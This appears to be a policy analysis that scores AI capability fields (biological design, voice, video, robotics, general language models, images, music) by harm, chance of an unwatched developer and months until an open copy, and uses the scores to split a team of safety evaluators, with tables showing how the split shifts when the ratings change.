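Each field gets three ratings. The first is the harm per month, in arbitrary points, if a dangerous ability spreads with no safeguards. The next is the chance that the first public release comes from a developer nobody is watching, since the new team adds little where others already test. The last is the number of months before an open copy appears, because a safeguard protects people only until they can get the same ability without it. Multiplying the three gives a score:

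score = harm per month × chance × months

| Field | Harm per month | Chance the developer is unwatched | Months until an open copy | Score | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| Voices | 5 | 0.7 | 8 | 28 | 14 |
| Video | 5 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Robots | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| General language models | 30 | 0.1 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Images | 5 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
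| Music | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The last column divides the evaluators in proportion to each field's score. This is the best split if the benefit of adding one more evaluator to a field equals its score divided by the number already there. One more evaluator would then add 32 ÷ 16 = 2 points in biological design, 28 ÷ 14 = 2 in voices, and 2 in every other field, so moving someone from one field to another would not help.

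Because the score is a product, doubling any one of a field's three ratings has the same effect. For biological design, it would raise the share from 16 people to 25. But the harm rating could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while the wait for an open copy is probably right to within a factor of three or so, and the chance can't exceed 1.

| Change | Biological design | General language models | Voices | People who change fields |
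|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Harm from biological design is 100, not 10 | 47 | 2 | 4 | 31 |
| Harm from general models is 300, not 30 | 8 | 32 | 7 | 26 |
| An open biology tool takes 12 months, not 4 | 31 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| The chance for general models is 0.5, not 0.1 | 11 | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| The chance for biological design is 1, not 0.8 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 3 |

The estimate of harm affects the allocation of staff more than any other input. It also explains much of the disagreement between those who would watch the largest developers and those who would watch dangerous domains. Someone who believes that general models could do ten times the harm listed in the first table should assign more than half the new team to them, even if there is only a one in ten chance that the developer is unwatched.

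The formula also assumes that evaluators protect people by getting developers to fix their models. If evaluators' main job is to warn banks, hospitals and the police, a short wait for an open copy is a reason to hurry, and the score should be divided by the months of waiting instead of multiplied by them. Biological design would then get 32 people, general models 12 and voices 7. That would move 21 people between fields, more than any of the changes to the chances or waiting times in the table.

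The harm rating also has the least evidence behind it, since no known attack has involved a biological model. The institute should probably assign its first few people to improving that rating. They could give volunteers with ordinary laboratory training a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, let half use the tools that RAND rated Red, and compare the two halves' success rates. If the tools made so little difference that the harm rating for biological design fell from 10 to 1, that field would keep 2 evaluators and voices would have the largest team, with 18.
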